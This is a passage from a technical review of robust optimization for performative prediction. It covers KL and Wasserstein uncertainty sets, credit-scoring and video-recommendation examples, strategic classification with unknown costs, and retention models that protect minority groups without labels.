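The exponential gives large losses extra weight, especially when $\mu$ is small. The term $\mu\rho$ penalizes a large $\mu$, so a larger radius leads to a smaller $\mu$ and more weight on the worst records. In the video example, the expression in braces is the ordinary performative risk plus $\theta^2/(2\mu) + 0.08\mu$. The sum of these two extra terms is smallest at $\mu = |\theta|/0.4$, where it equals $0.4\,|\theta|$, the same penalty as before.

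This suggests an algorithm that alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Pick a starting value for $\mu$.
2. Hold $\mu$ fixed and find the $\theta$ with the lowest average of $e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\mu}$ on the data that $\theta$ would produce.
3. Hold $\theta$ fixed and find the best $\mu$, which is a simple search because the expression is convex in $\mu$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\mu$ stops changing.

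If the platform starts at $\mu = 5$, the successive models are 1.43, 1.28 and 1.23, approaching 1.2, while $\mu$ approaches 3. Step 2 is the ordinary search for a performative optimum with a different loss, so an institution can use the two-stage or plug-in method for it. Once the institution has a nominal map, it needs no further deployments. The alternation is guaranteed to find the best model only under strong convexity. Otherwise it may stop at a point where neither step brings improvement, even though a better model exists.

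The formula also identifies the worst-case distribution, which is the predicted distribution with each record reweighted in proportion to $e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\mu}$. For $\theta = 1.2$ and $\mu = 3$, this reweighting puts more weight on short viewing times and lowers the mean from 1.3 to 0.9.

A simpler version skips the search for $\mu$. The institution picks a number $\alpha$, called the tilt, and minimizes the tilted risk

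$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[e^{\alpha\,\ell(z;\theta)}\big].$$

This gives the same model as the robust method when the radius is chosen so that $\mu = 1/\alpha$. In the example, $\alpha = 1/3$ gives $\theta = 1.2$, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the solution approaches the ordinary optimum. The tilted version requires only one optimization, but $\alpha$ is harder to interpret than a radius. Both versions are sensitive to bad records. At $\alpha = 1/3$, a record whose loss is 3 higher than another's counts 2.7 times as much, and one whose loss is 30 higher counts about 22,000 times as much.

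### What the error bounds show

Xue and Sun compare the two approaches by their excess risk, which is a model's true performative risk minus the lowest possible one. For the ordinary optimum of the nominal map, they prove

$$\text{excess risk} \le \sqrt{2}\,B\,\max_{\theta}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{true}}(\theta)\,\|\,D(\theta))},$$

where $B$ is the largest size the loss can have. For the robust optimum they give

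$$\text{excess risk} \le \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}[\ell]} + \text{terms that shrink faster than } \sqrt{\rho},$$

provided that the true data at the robust model lie within the radius. The variance is that of the true optimum's loss on the data that the nominal map predicts for it. The bound for the ordinary optimum depends on how wrong the nominal map is for every possible model, including ones that nobody would deploy. The bound for the robust optimum depends only on the radius and on the loss at a single model.

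The contrast is weaker than it looks because, as Xue and Sun acknowledge, both formulas are upper limits that may be far from the actual excess. The bound for the ordinary optimum is also looser than necessary, because it uses the map's maximum error over all models, while the proof needs the error at only two, the deployed model and the true optimum.

The printed robust bound is too small because the proof leaves out the amount by which the nominal map overstates the risk of the true optimum. Suppose a platform assumes no response and uses a radius of 0.02, but the true value is $a = 0.25$. Its robust model is $\theta = 0.8$, and the true data there have a divergence of exactly 0.02, so the condition holds. The true risk is $-0.64$ and the best possible is $-1$, so the excess is 0.36, but the printed bound is only 0.28. Restoring the missing term, along with a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ that Xue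 and Sun's worked example requires, raises the bound to 1.4, which is correct but too loose to favor either approach. The guarantee that the true risk stays below the robust risk still holds because it does not depend on this bound.

### Choosing the radius

The table shows the robust model for several radii in the video example, when the platform estimates $a = 0.25$.

| Radius $\rho$ | Robust model | Divergence if nobody responds | Risk if $a = 0.25$ | Risk if nobody responds |
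|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.125 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.080 | −0.96 | −0.32 |
| 0.056 | 1.33 | 0.056 | −0.889 | −0.444 |
| 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.045 | −0.84 | −0.48 |
| 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.020 | −0.64 | −0.48 |

Even a small radius is useful. At a radius of 0.02, the platform gives up 0.04 if its estimate is right and gains 0.32 if nobody responds. In the second case, the true data lie outside the set, so the guarantee does not apply. Increasing the radius from 0.08 to 0.18 makes the result worse in one case and no better in the other. At 0.5 or more, the robust choice is not to promote the series.

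Xue and Sun propose two ways to set the radius. In post-fitting calibration, the institution lists the responses it wants protection against. For each candidate radius, it fits the robust model and estimates how far the data under each listed response would be from the predicted data. It chooses the smallest radius that covers them all. In Xue and Sun's credit test, the estimated divergence falls as the radius grows, so repeatedly halving the search interval finds this radius quickly. In the video example, protection against "nobody responds" requires a radius of $1/18$, or about 0.056. The robust model is then 4/3, which happens to be the stable point, so the platform reaches it without retraining.

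The alternative is a calibration set, a small sample from the population where the model will be used. The institution fits robust models for several radii and keeps the one that does best on the sample. Xue and Sun needed only 125 such records in their experiment with a majority and a minority group. But they knew the response and could calculate how the sampled people would react to each candidate model. A bank that does not know the response would again need trial deployments to test each candidate on real applicants.

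A radius derived from a formal guarantee can be far too large. For an institution that wants to protect a subgroup making up at least 20 percent of the population, Xue and Sun suggest a radius of $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.6$, but warn that this may be too conservative. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) describes the same difficulty with machine-learning predictions in general. Many of these predictions are usually accurate, but the provable limit on their error is so loose that planning for the worst case within it is useless. The paper aims for decisions that do well when the prediction is accurate and get worse only gradually when it is not.

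### Credit scoring with a wrong response

Xue and Sun tested the method on the public credit dataset that Perdomo and colleagues had used. The records were real, and the applicants' responses were simulated. Applicants could change three of nine features. Each applicant shifted these features by $-\epsilon\,\theta_S$, where $\theta_S$ is the model's weights on them and $\epsilon$ is the strength of the response, which depends on how easy it is to manipulate the features. The simulated bank always assumed $\epsilon = 0.5$, while the true value ranged from 0 to 1.

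As the radius grew, the robust model's risk varied less with the true value of $\epsilon$. The wider the range of possible true values, the more the robust model could improve on the ordinary optimum in the worst case, but it did worse than the ordinary optimum when the radius was too large. Post-fitting calibration avoided such radii, and its worst-case results were close to the best achievable when the true value could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0 to 1.

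Xue and Sun also measured the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates among defaulters and non-defaulters. By this measure, a robust model with a radius of 0.04 did better than the ordinary optimum at every true value, even at 0.5, where the bank's assumption was correct. This is possible because both methods minimize a smooth loss that only approximates the number of wrong decisions.

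In their other credit experiment, the bank has observed the data under three deployed models: one with all weights at zero, one with a weight on the first feature only, and one with a weight on the second only. It therefore knows how applicants respond on these two features, and it assumes that they don't respond on the other seven. The actual response on those seven can have any strength from $-1$ to 1. The ordinary optimum had the lower risk when the assumption was right, but the tilted model had the lower worst-case risk when the strength could be as far from zero as 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

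The bank's problem is easier in this simulation than it would be in practice, because every simulated applicant shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the bank misjudges $\epsilon$, it has in effect put its cutoff in the wrong place, and it could correct this after deployment by moving it. Real applicants differ in what they can change. An error about who responds would alter the ranking, and moving the cutoff would not fix that.

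### Responses that produce new kinds of records

Like the chi-squared divergence in Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem, the KL divergence is infinite if the alternative distribution contains any record that the original one rules out. So if an institution builds a KL set around a finite sample, the distributions in the set can differ from the sample in how often each observed record occurs, but they cannot include a record that the sample lacks. Suppose a bank's records show applicants with 2, 4 and 6 open credit lines, and each of them closes one line to look safer. The new values are 1, 3 and 5. The KL divergence between the old and new data is infinite, however large the sample, while the earth mover's distance is only 1.

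This problem does not arise in the video example, because a normal distribution gives every value some probability. In the credit test, Xue and Sun get around it by treating the records as normally distributed when they estimate the divergence. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) raise the objection against an earlier method of robust retraining in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*. A set of this kind around a finite sample contains no continuous distribution, so it cannot contain the population's distribution if that is continuous.

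A Wasserstein set avoids this by including every distribution within a given earth mover's distance, even those with records no one has observed. With this set, the penalty for the robust performative optimum is the radius times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data. In the video example, a Wasserstein-1 radius of 0.4 adds $0.4\,|\theta|$, the same penalty as the KL radius of 0.08, so the robust model is again 1.2. Xue and Sun leave the algorithm for this version to future work. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) uses interpolation to build Wasserstein sets for problems such as pricing, where the decision affects an unknown distribution.

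### Robust retraining

Jia and colleagues instead use Wasserstein sets to account for limited samples. Their institution collects new data after each deployment, so it observes the actual response and doesn't need a map to predict it, but it sees only a limited sample of the population each round. In their method, repeated robust risk minimization, the institution draws a Wasserstein set around each new sample, finds the model with the lowest worst-case loss over that set, deploys it and repeats. The goal is a robust stable point, a model that is already the robust best fit to the data its deployment produces.

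In the video example with $a = 0.25$ and a radius of 0.4, each best fit is 0.4 lower than in ordinary retraining. The models therefore converge to 0.8, while the robust optimum with the same allowance is 1.2. The true risk at 0.8 is $-0.64$, worse than both the $-0.84$ of the robust optimum and the $-0.889$ of ordinary retraining. This comparison assumes unlimited data, so there is no sampling error and protecting against it only raises the true risk.

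For some losses and a suitable choice of distance, Jia and colleagues show that the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. With a Wasserstein radius $\tau$ (tau) and a constant $L$ for the steepness of the loss, the penalty is $\tau L(\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + 1)$. Retraining then converges if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma + 2\tau L}{\beta},$$

where ordinary retraining requires $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Robustness thus makes retraining more stable, for the same reason that adding a penalty to ordinary retraining does. The loss itself need not be strongly convex.

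This gain in stability depends on the squared penalty, which requires an unusually broad set. Jia and colleagues' worst case can include loss terms that no change in an applicant's features could produce. If only the features can change, the penalty for their logistic model is $\tau L\lVert\theta\rVert$, without the square. That penalty is not strongly convex and does not relax the condition, so in the video example the radius of 0.4 moved the stable point but did not speed up convergence.

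Their credit simulation compared robust and ordinary retraining over 50 rounds, with 200 training records, about 3,600 test records and 50 repetitions. Robust retraining converged faster, though it too diverged when the response was very strong. On the test records, it did little better than ordinary retraining when the response was weak, but consistently better when the response was strong. The robust method here amounts to ordinary retraining with a squared penalty, so a team can try it by raising a setting that most training software already offers.

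### Pricing the worst case instead of limiting it

With a fixed radius, the worst-case distribution can be hard to compute. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, replace the limit with a price. An imagined adversary may alter each record $z$ to any $z'$, but pays $\lambda$ times the squared distance:

$$f(\theta, z) = \max_{z'}\ \big[\ell(z';\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\,\lVert z - z'\rVert^2\big].$$

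A high penalty allows only small changes and corresponds to a small radius. The penalty can depend on the model, so an institution can choose more protection where it trusts its data less. The problem also splits into a separate search for each record.

Two proposed algorithms search for a robust stable point. In each round, the institution deploys its model, collects records and computes the worst altered version of each record. Robust repeated risk minimization then fits the next model fully to the altered records, while robust repeated gradient descent takes only one small gradient step on them.

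The convergence proofs require the loss to be smooth and strongly convex in the parameters, the penalty to be high enough that each record has a single worst version, and the response to be weak enough. Under these conditions, both algorithms approach a unique robust stable point at a steady rate. If the worst versions are only approximate, the models end up near that point.

In the video example with a constant price, the worst version of each viewing time is $\theta/(2\lambda)$ lower than the original. Full refitting gives

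$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \Big(a - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)\theta_t,$$

and the condition in the theorem becomes $|a| + 1/(2\lambda) < 1$. This is stricter than the condition $|a| < 1$ for ordinary retraining, so here robustness makes convergence harder to guarantee. With $a = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$ the models go 0, 1, 0.75, 0.81 and settle at 0.8. With $a = -0.8$, ordinary retraining converges, but the robust version multiplies each change by $-1.3$ and swings ever more widely.

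The instability arises because the algorithm computes the altered records for the old model and keeps them fixed while it fits the new one. If the platform instead minimized the average of $f$ in each round and let the altered records change with the model, it would converge to the same stable points whenever $|a| < 1 + 1/(2\lambda)$. Robust gradient descent also avoids this instability, because it requires only $|a| < 1$ and a small enough step.

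Wang and colleagues ran both algorithms on the same credit data, again with three changeable features and the same shift for every applicant. Full refitting converged within 20 rounds at sensitivities from 1 to 100, with larger swings at the higher values. Gradient descent was slower, and at a sensitivity of 100 its models kept oscillating within a limited region.

They also compared accuracy after applicants had responded, at sensitivities from 0 to 80. Ordinary training was the most accurate at 0, when nobody responded, but both the Wasserstein method and a KL-based robust method were more accurate at every positive sensitivity. On data from before applicants responded, the robust models became less accurate as the sensitivity rose, so a bank that tested them only on its existing records might have rejected them.

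After the response, the Wasserstein model's accuracy even increased with the sensitivity. The increase must come from the weights and cutoff the model learned, because the simulated response shifts every applicant by the same amount, which leaves the two classes exactly as separable as before. This rules out Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the robust model moves applicants into positions where a straight line separates defaulters from the rest more easily.

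### Small errors that matter and small errors that don't

Planning for a range of responses is worth the effort only if a reasonable single guess would do much worse, which is not the case for some responses. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study yes-or-no predictions that change a person's outcome. A pessimistic diagnosis, for example, might worsen a disease through stress. If the outcome would otherwise occur with probability $p$, it occurs with probability $a_1p + a_2$ after a positive prediction and $a_3p + a_4$ after a negative one. The institution has data only from before deployment, and knows only an interval for each of the four numbers $a_1, \dots, a_4$.

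Let $w$ be the total length of these intervals. Kirev and colleagues prove that if the institution uses the midpoints and has plenty of data, its error rate is at most $w$ above the lowest possible. They also prove that in the worst case, any method's error rate is at least $w/4$ above the lowest possible. Robust training could therefore improve on the midpoint guarantee by at most a factor of four. When the response is this simple, running a small experiment to narrow the intervals may be a better use of effort than robust training.

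Applicants who change their features to cross a cutoff are a harder case. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) considers an institution that must commit to one classifier without knowing what it costs people to change each feature. The paper is meant for settings such as educational testing, where trying several rules on real people may be unethical. In its model, a person changes features only if this turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth.

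An example with one feature shows how sensitive the error rate can be to the assumed cost of raising a score. Suppose good applicants have scores around 2 and bad applicants around $-2$, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups are equally large. An acceptance is worth 1, and raising the score by one point costs 0.10, so applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points. A bank that expects this sets its cutoff at 10. Everyone with an original score above 0 is then accepted, and the error rate is 2.3 percent, the same as if nobody could manipulate their score. But if the true cost is 0.125 and the cutoff stays at 10, applicants can gain only 8 points. Those with original scores below 2 are rejected, including half of the good applicants, and the error rate rises to 25 percent.

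The bank in this example was being cautious when it assumed that manipulation was easier than it really was. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that such caution can fail because some manipulation helps the institution. A good applicant who would otherwise be wrongly rejected can raise their score enough to be accepted. If the bank overestimates how much people can raise their scores, it sets a cutoff that these applicants cannot reach.

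The bank does better if it plans for the whole range of costs from 0.10 to 0.125. Applicants can gain between 8 and 10 points at these costs. A cutoff of 9 minimizes the worst-case error rate, which is 8 percent at either end of the range. With a single feature, the bank could have reached the same cutoff by guessing a cost of about 0.11. With many features, the most harmful cost depends on the classifier's weights, so the bank has to search for the weights and the cost together.

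Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that if the guessed cost matrix differs at all from the true one, there is a population in which a classifier can be perfect under the guessed costs and no better than a coin flip under the true ones. That population is chosen to make the guess fail, but they also find large losses when both classes are normally distributed. Features that are easy to change cause the most trouble, because the distance a person can move is inversely proportional to the cost, so a small error in a low cost becomes a large error in the distance.

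Their method looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of possible costs. For a classifier with weights $\beta$ and a label $y$ of 1 or $-1$, the loss is

$$\max\{0,\ 1 - y\,(\beta^{\top}x + u_*\lVert\beta\rVert_*)\}.$$

Here $\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ is the most that a person's score can rise per unit of cost, and $u_*$ is the most a person would spend, so their product, $u_*\lVert\beta\rVert_*$, is the largest possible gain from manipulation. The loss is not convex, but adding a penalty proportional to this product makes it convex for every cost in the set at once.

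The unknown costs affect this loss only through the number $\lVert\beta\rVert_*$. An algorithm can therefore find the worst cost for any classifier by sorting the training records and checking the points where the loss changes slope. One version does this on the full dataset at each step, then adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss under that cost. Another version, for data too large to process at once, keeps a grid of possible costs, gives more weight to those under which the classifier does badly, and adjusts the classifier to reduce the weighted average loss. In both versions, the gap between the classifier's worst-case loss and the lowest possible worst-case loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps.

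The guarantee holds even if people's costs change over time, as long as those costs stay within the set. It also assumes that people respond rationally and that the institution knows how much an acceptance is worth to them. The paper's support for the method is theoretical. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same loss for a firm that decides in two stages. The firm knows the costs in the first stage but not in the second, where the set of costs it has to plan for depends on its own decisions.

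## Keeping small groups from shrinking

A company that misjudges how people respond can often correct its model when new records arrive, but it can learn little from people who have left. A badly served group, like the non-native speakers using voice assistants, shrinks and supplies less data, and the next model serves it even worse. The average loss may still improve every round because the users with the highest losses are no longer counted.

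Robust training can interrupt this loop as well as protect against misjudged responses. With a suitable set of distributions, it protects every group above a certain size, even if the company does not know who belongs to which group.

### A model of who stays

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the loop with one equation per group. Let $n_k$ be the expected number of users from group $k$. Retention, written $\nu$ (nu), is the share of them who stay, and it falls as the group's average loss rises. In each round, $b_k$ new members also arrive:

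$$n_k^{(t+1)} = n_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(\mathrm{Risk}(\theta_t, D_k)\big) + b_k.$$

The company then fits its next model to the users it has. The records within each group never change, so the model affects the data only by changing each group's share of the users.

Group sizes are at a resting point if this process leaves them unchanged. The model there is a stable point, but the group sizes may still be unstable, meaning that a small chance imbalance between the groups grows. Hashimoto and colleagues give a condition for this when $K$ groups have equal sizes and equal losses $R$, and the loss is strongly convex. The resting point is unstable if

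$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L^{\top}\big) > \frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}.$$

Here $\nabla L$ lists the slope of each group's loss at the current model, $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The left side measures how much the groups' losses change when their shares change slightly. It is large when the groups need very different models. On the right, $1-\nu(R)$ is the share of users who leave each round, and $-\nu'(R)$ is the rate at which retention falls as loss rises.

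### Two groups and one number

In the simplest example from Hashimoto and colleagues, every record is 1 in one group and $-1$ in the other, and the model is a single number $\theta$ fit with squared error. If the groups are equally large, the best fit is $\theta = 0$ and everyone has a loss of 1. The slopes of the two losses there are $-2$ and 2 and the curvature is 2, so the left side of the condition is 4. With retention $\nu(R) = e^{-R}$, the right side is $2(1-e^{-1})/e^{-1} \approx 3.4$. The left side is larger, so equal treatment is an unstable resting point.

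A small imbalance between two groups grows from one round to the next. Suppose one group's share exceeds the other's by $d$. The best fit moves to $\theta = d$, which lowers the larger group's loss and raises the smaller group's. The gap among the users who stay is then about $3d$. These users make up only 37 percent of the next round, and the rest are newcomers split evenly between the groups, so the new gap is about $0.37 \times 3d$, or $1.10\,d$.

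Starting from a 51 to 49 split, the model gives roughly these results:

| Round | Share of smaller group | Its loss | Loss of larger group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 43% | 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 18% | 2.7 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

A team that watched only the average would see steady progress. In the end the model fits the larger group perfectly, but 98 percent of the smaller group leave every round, so almost all its members are newcomers.

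The number of people who leave is a poor guide to this danger. If users are twice as sensitive to loss, so that $\nu(R) = e^{-2R}$, only 14 percent stay each round at the even split. Most users are then newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group, so a small gap shrinks by about a third per round. If users are half as sensitive, so that $\nu(R) = e^{-R/2}$, 61 percent stay and the gap grows by 21 percent per round.

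No retention function can keep the groups balanced if training minimizes absolute error instead of squared error. The best fit is then the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as that group has more than half the users.

### Protection without group labels

If a company knew who belonged to each group, it could minimize the highest group loss directly. Makers of speech recognizers or translation systems often lack this information, or don't know in advance which groups need protection. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimization with the chi-square divergence,

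$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{q(z)}{p(z)} - 1\right)^2\right],$$

where $q(z)$ and $p(z)$ are the likelihoods of a record under $Q$ and $P$.

A group that makes up a share $s$ of the population can't be more than $1/s$ times as dense as the whole population anywhere. For any group of at most half the population, its divergence from the whole is therefore at most

$$\rho = \left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)^2.$$

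A set with this radius around the population contains the group's own distribution, so the worst-case loss over the set is at least as high as the group's loss. A company that keeps the worst-case loss low therefore keeps the group's loss low. If $s$ is the smallest share any group might have, one radius covers all the groups. It also covers combinations, such as older speakers with a regional accent, provided they make up at least that share of the population.

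The radius is 16 for a share of 0.2 and 361 for a share of 0.05. With a radius $\rho$, the smallest fraction of records that can make up an entire worst case is $1/(1+\rho)$, which is 5.9 percent at a radius of 16 and 0.28 percent at 361. These radii are cautious because both fractions are far smaller than the groups the company set out to protect.

A smaller radius is enough. The ratio $q/p$ averages 1 over the population and never exceeds $1/s$, so its square averages at most $1/s$, and the divergence is at most $1/s - 1$.

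| Smallest share to protect | Published radius | Smallest possible worst case | Sufficient radius | Smallest possible worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 5.9% of records | 4 | 20% of records |
| 0.05 | 361 | 0.28% of records | 19 | 5% of records |

In the earlier example, 70 percent of records equal 1 (group A) and 30 percent equal 0 (group B), so the ordinary best fit is 0.7. With a radius of $1/0.3 - 1 \approx 2.33$, the worst case can consist entirely of group B or entirely of group A. The robust fit is then 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.25, even though training never uses group labels.

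### The cut-off and the training procedure

As with the KL set, the worst-case loss equals a minimum over a single extra number, here $\eta$ (eta):

$$\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\sqrt{1+\rho}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[(\ell(z;\theta)-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} + \eta\Big\}.$$

The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero, so records with a loss below $\eta$ have no influence, and those with a loss above $\eta$ count more the further the loss exceeds it. Hashimoto and colleagues give the constant as $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$, which applies when the chi-square divergence is defined with an extra factor of one half.

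At $\theta = 0.7$ in the example, A's loss is 0.09 and B's is 0.49. Any cut-off between these two values removes A from the calculation, and with a radius of 2.33 the formula gives exactly B's loss.

Training has four steps:

1. Choose a cut-off $\eta$.
2. Train the model to minimize the average of $(\ell(z;\theta)-\eta)_+^2$.
3. Put the resulting model and cut-off into the expression in braces.
4. Try other cut-offs, and keep the one with the lowest result.

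If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the result in step 3 is convex in $\eta$, so repeatedly halving the search interval finds the best cut-off. Step 2 needs only a small change to ordinary gradient training, so the method can be used with neural networks. Every cut-off gives a valid upper limit on the highest group loss, so a careless search reduces accuracy but does not invalidate the limit.

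The limit is close to the true value when members of the same group have similar losses. It is loose when losses vary a lot within groups, because the worst case can then combine the members with the highest losses from every group. The problem is extreme when the loss simply counts errors. At a radius of 16, the worst-case error rate reaches 100 percent once the model gets 5.9 percent of all records wrong, because the worst case can then consist entirely of errors. Hashimoto and colleagues train with smooth losses instead in their experiments.

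### Keeping a group's share above a floor

Low loss in one round does not guarantee that the group will still be large enough to protect in the next. Hashimoto and colleagues prove a condition for this. Let $s_{\min}$ be the floor, and suppose that group $k$ has more than this share both of current users and of newcomers. Suppose also that every group's retention is below $\nu_{\max}$, and that the total number of users is at most the number of newcomers per round divided by $1-\nu_{\max}$. The group's share then stays above the floor if

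$$\nu\big(\mathrm{Risk}(\theta_t, D_k)\big) \ \ge\ 1 - (1-\nu_{\max})\,\frac{c_k}{s_{\min}},$$

where $c_k$ is the group's share of newcomers.

For example, suppose the floor is 20 percent, the group makes up 30 percent of newcomers and $\nu_{\max}$ is 90 percent. The platform then has to retain at least 85 percent of the group each round. If the group made up 40 percent of newcomers, retaining 80 percent would be enough. If it made up barely more than 20 percent, the platform would have to retain almost 90 percent.

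Without labels, the company can check the condition using the worst-case loss, which is at least as high as the loss of any group it protects. But it also needs to know the retention function and each group's share of newcomers. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice. The condition may also be impossible to meet, because there may be no available model that brings every group's loss low enough.

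Robust training can still help when the condition fails. In the example with records of 1 and $-1$, the robust fit stays at $\theta = 0$ as long as the smaller group's share is at least $1/(1+\rho)$. Both groups then retain 37 percent of their members each round and gain equal numbers of newcomers, so the gap between them shrinks to 37 percent of its previous size. Hashimoto and colleagues find the same effect for three groups at the corners of a triangle, where robust training makes equal shares the only stable outcome, while ordinary training is stable only when one group dominates.

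### The simulated classification task

Their simulated task begins with two groups of equal size. Each group is a cloud of points in a plane, divided into two classes. The horizontal axis separates the classes well in both groups, but the best line for one group alone does no better than chance on the other. Each round, a logistic regression is trained on the current users, members leave in proportion to their group's error rate, and 1,000 newcomers join each group.

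With ordinary training, the model is accurate for both groups at first. Chance differences then leave one group slightly smaller, and the line begins to tilt toward the other group's best fit. In most of the ten runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. By round 500, that group's share of the data was close to zero, even though newcomers kept arriving, because the other group had accumulated so many users.

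The robust version used a cut-off of 0.95, chosen for a smallest group share of 0.2, and kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80 percent throughout. In a separate check with unequal groups, accuracy was 75 percent for a group with only 1 percent of the data, well beyond what the choice of 0.2 guarantees. The task suits the method because a single line can serve both groups, and robust training only has to stay near it. Hashimoto and colleagues also tried the method on an autocomplete tool with crowd workers, where it raised the minority group's retention.

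### Robust retraining when records change too

In that retention model, people leave but don't change their behavior. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, model both responses by combining this kind of robust training with a distribution map. They use the robust retraining described earlier, but replace the Wasserstein sets with divergence sets of fixed radius.

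They prove that this procedure converges to a single robust stable point if

$$\omega\,\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

This is the condition for ordinary retraining with an extra constant $\omega$ (omega). Let $D^*(\theta)$ be the distribution in the set around $D(\theta)$ that is worst for the model $\theta$. The constant limits how much further this worst case moves than the data themselves:

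$$W_1(D^*(\theta), D^*(\theta')) \le \omega\, W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')).$$

If $\omega = 2$, the theorem holds only up to half the sensitivity. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ now describe the smoothness and strong convexity of the worst-case loss, which may be less smooth than the ordinary loss.

Peet-Pare and colleagues repeated Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation with both robust and ordinary retraining, using 18,358 records and running 30 rounds at each of four response strengths. (The main text gives the weakest as 0.01, the appendix as 0.1.)

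| Response strength | Ordinary retraining | Robust retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Converged | Converged |
| 1 | Did not fully converge | Converged |
| 10 | Stayed within a small region | Stayed within a small region |
| 100 | Did not converge | Did not converge |

Robust retraining was thus at least as stable as ordinary retraining on these data. The test does not confirm the theorem's explanation, because Peet-Pare and colleagues report no value for $\omega$.

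### The objection to the theorem

Jia and colleagues call two of the theorem's assumptions unrealistic: the smoothness of the worst-case loss and the existence of $\omega$. The example with 70 percent ones and 30 percent zeros supports this criticism, even if nobody responds to the model. The worst case consists of group B, whose records are all 0, when $\theta$ is slightly above 0.5, and of group A, whose records are all 1, when $\theta$ is slightly below 0.5. A tiny change in $\theta$ can therefore move the worst case by a distance of 1 while the data stay the same, so no value of $\omega$ is large enough. The worst-case loss also has a kink at 0.5, so it is not smooth there. Both assumptions fail at the model that treats the groups equally, even though robust retraining reaches that model in one round.

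Strong convexity is less of a problem, because Jia and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is strongly convex whenever the ordinary loss is. Peet-Pare and colleagues say in their appendix that they do not know when their other conditions hold, and suggest that some regularity in how the worst case changes would be necessary.

The printed proof has another gap because it assumes that the next robust model is the best fit to the old model's worst-case distribution. In the example, the worst case for $\theta = 0.7$ is group B alone, whose best fit is 0, but the robust fit is 0.5. Updating the model as the proof assumes would move it from 0.7 to 0, after which it would alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

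Jia and colleagues, and later Wang and colleagues, get convergence under conditions that are easier to check, mainly on the loss itself. But they use Wasserstein sets, for which a group's share alone no longer determines the radius. The radius must be at least the distance from the whole population's data to the group's, which also depends on how different the group's records are. In the example, that distance is 0.7 for group B. If B's records were all $-9$ instead of 0, it would be 7, even though the group would be the same size.

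### Convergence does not make a model fair

Ordinary retraining can converge while treating people very unequally, as Jin and colleagues stress. In the example with records of 1 and $-1$, it settles on a model that is perfect for one group and drives the other away. Peet-Pare and colleagues argue that robust retraining should lead to fair stable points, because it gives extra weight to people whom the model serves badly. How a robust stable point treats each group still depends on the radius, the groups and their responses, so convergence alone does not show that it is fair.

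Robust retraining has the intended effect in a simple simulation by Peet-Pare and colleagues. A minority with 20 percent of the data has a fixed mean of 4, while the majority's mean moves to half the model's prediction, $\theta$. Ordinary retraining fits the overall mean, $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times \theta/2$, and settles at 1.33, which is 2.67 from the minority's mean and 0.67 from the majority's. Robust retraining fits the midpoint between the two means and settles at 2.67, about 1.33 from each.

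Robust retraining can fail when the minority responds more strongly than the majority, because putting extra weight on the minority also puts extra weight on its response. Suppose the minority's mean moves to twice the prediction, while the majority's still moves to half of it. The overall mean is then $0.8\,\theta$, so ordinary retraining shrinks the prediction toward zero. The midpoint of the two group means is $1.25\,\theta$, so under robust retraining the prediction grows by a quarter each round and never settles.

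The groups' losses may differ even after robust retraining settles. Suppose group B's records have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, while group A's all equal 1. B's loss is then $2 + \theta^2$, and A's is $(1-\theta)^2$. The model $\theta = 0$ minimizes the higher of the two losses. Compared with $\theta = 0.7$, it lowers B's loss from 2.49 to 2 but raises A's by more, from 0.09 to 1. B's loss is still higher than A's because its records are harder to predict.

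The radius also matters. In one of Peet-Pare and colleagues' tests, a cut-off radius that balanced the groups when they were split 80 to 20 favored the minority when they were split 60 to 40. They note that an institution with group labels could tune the radius until the groups fare equally, but that needing labels largely defeats the purpose of the method.

### Outliers, loans and admissions

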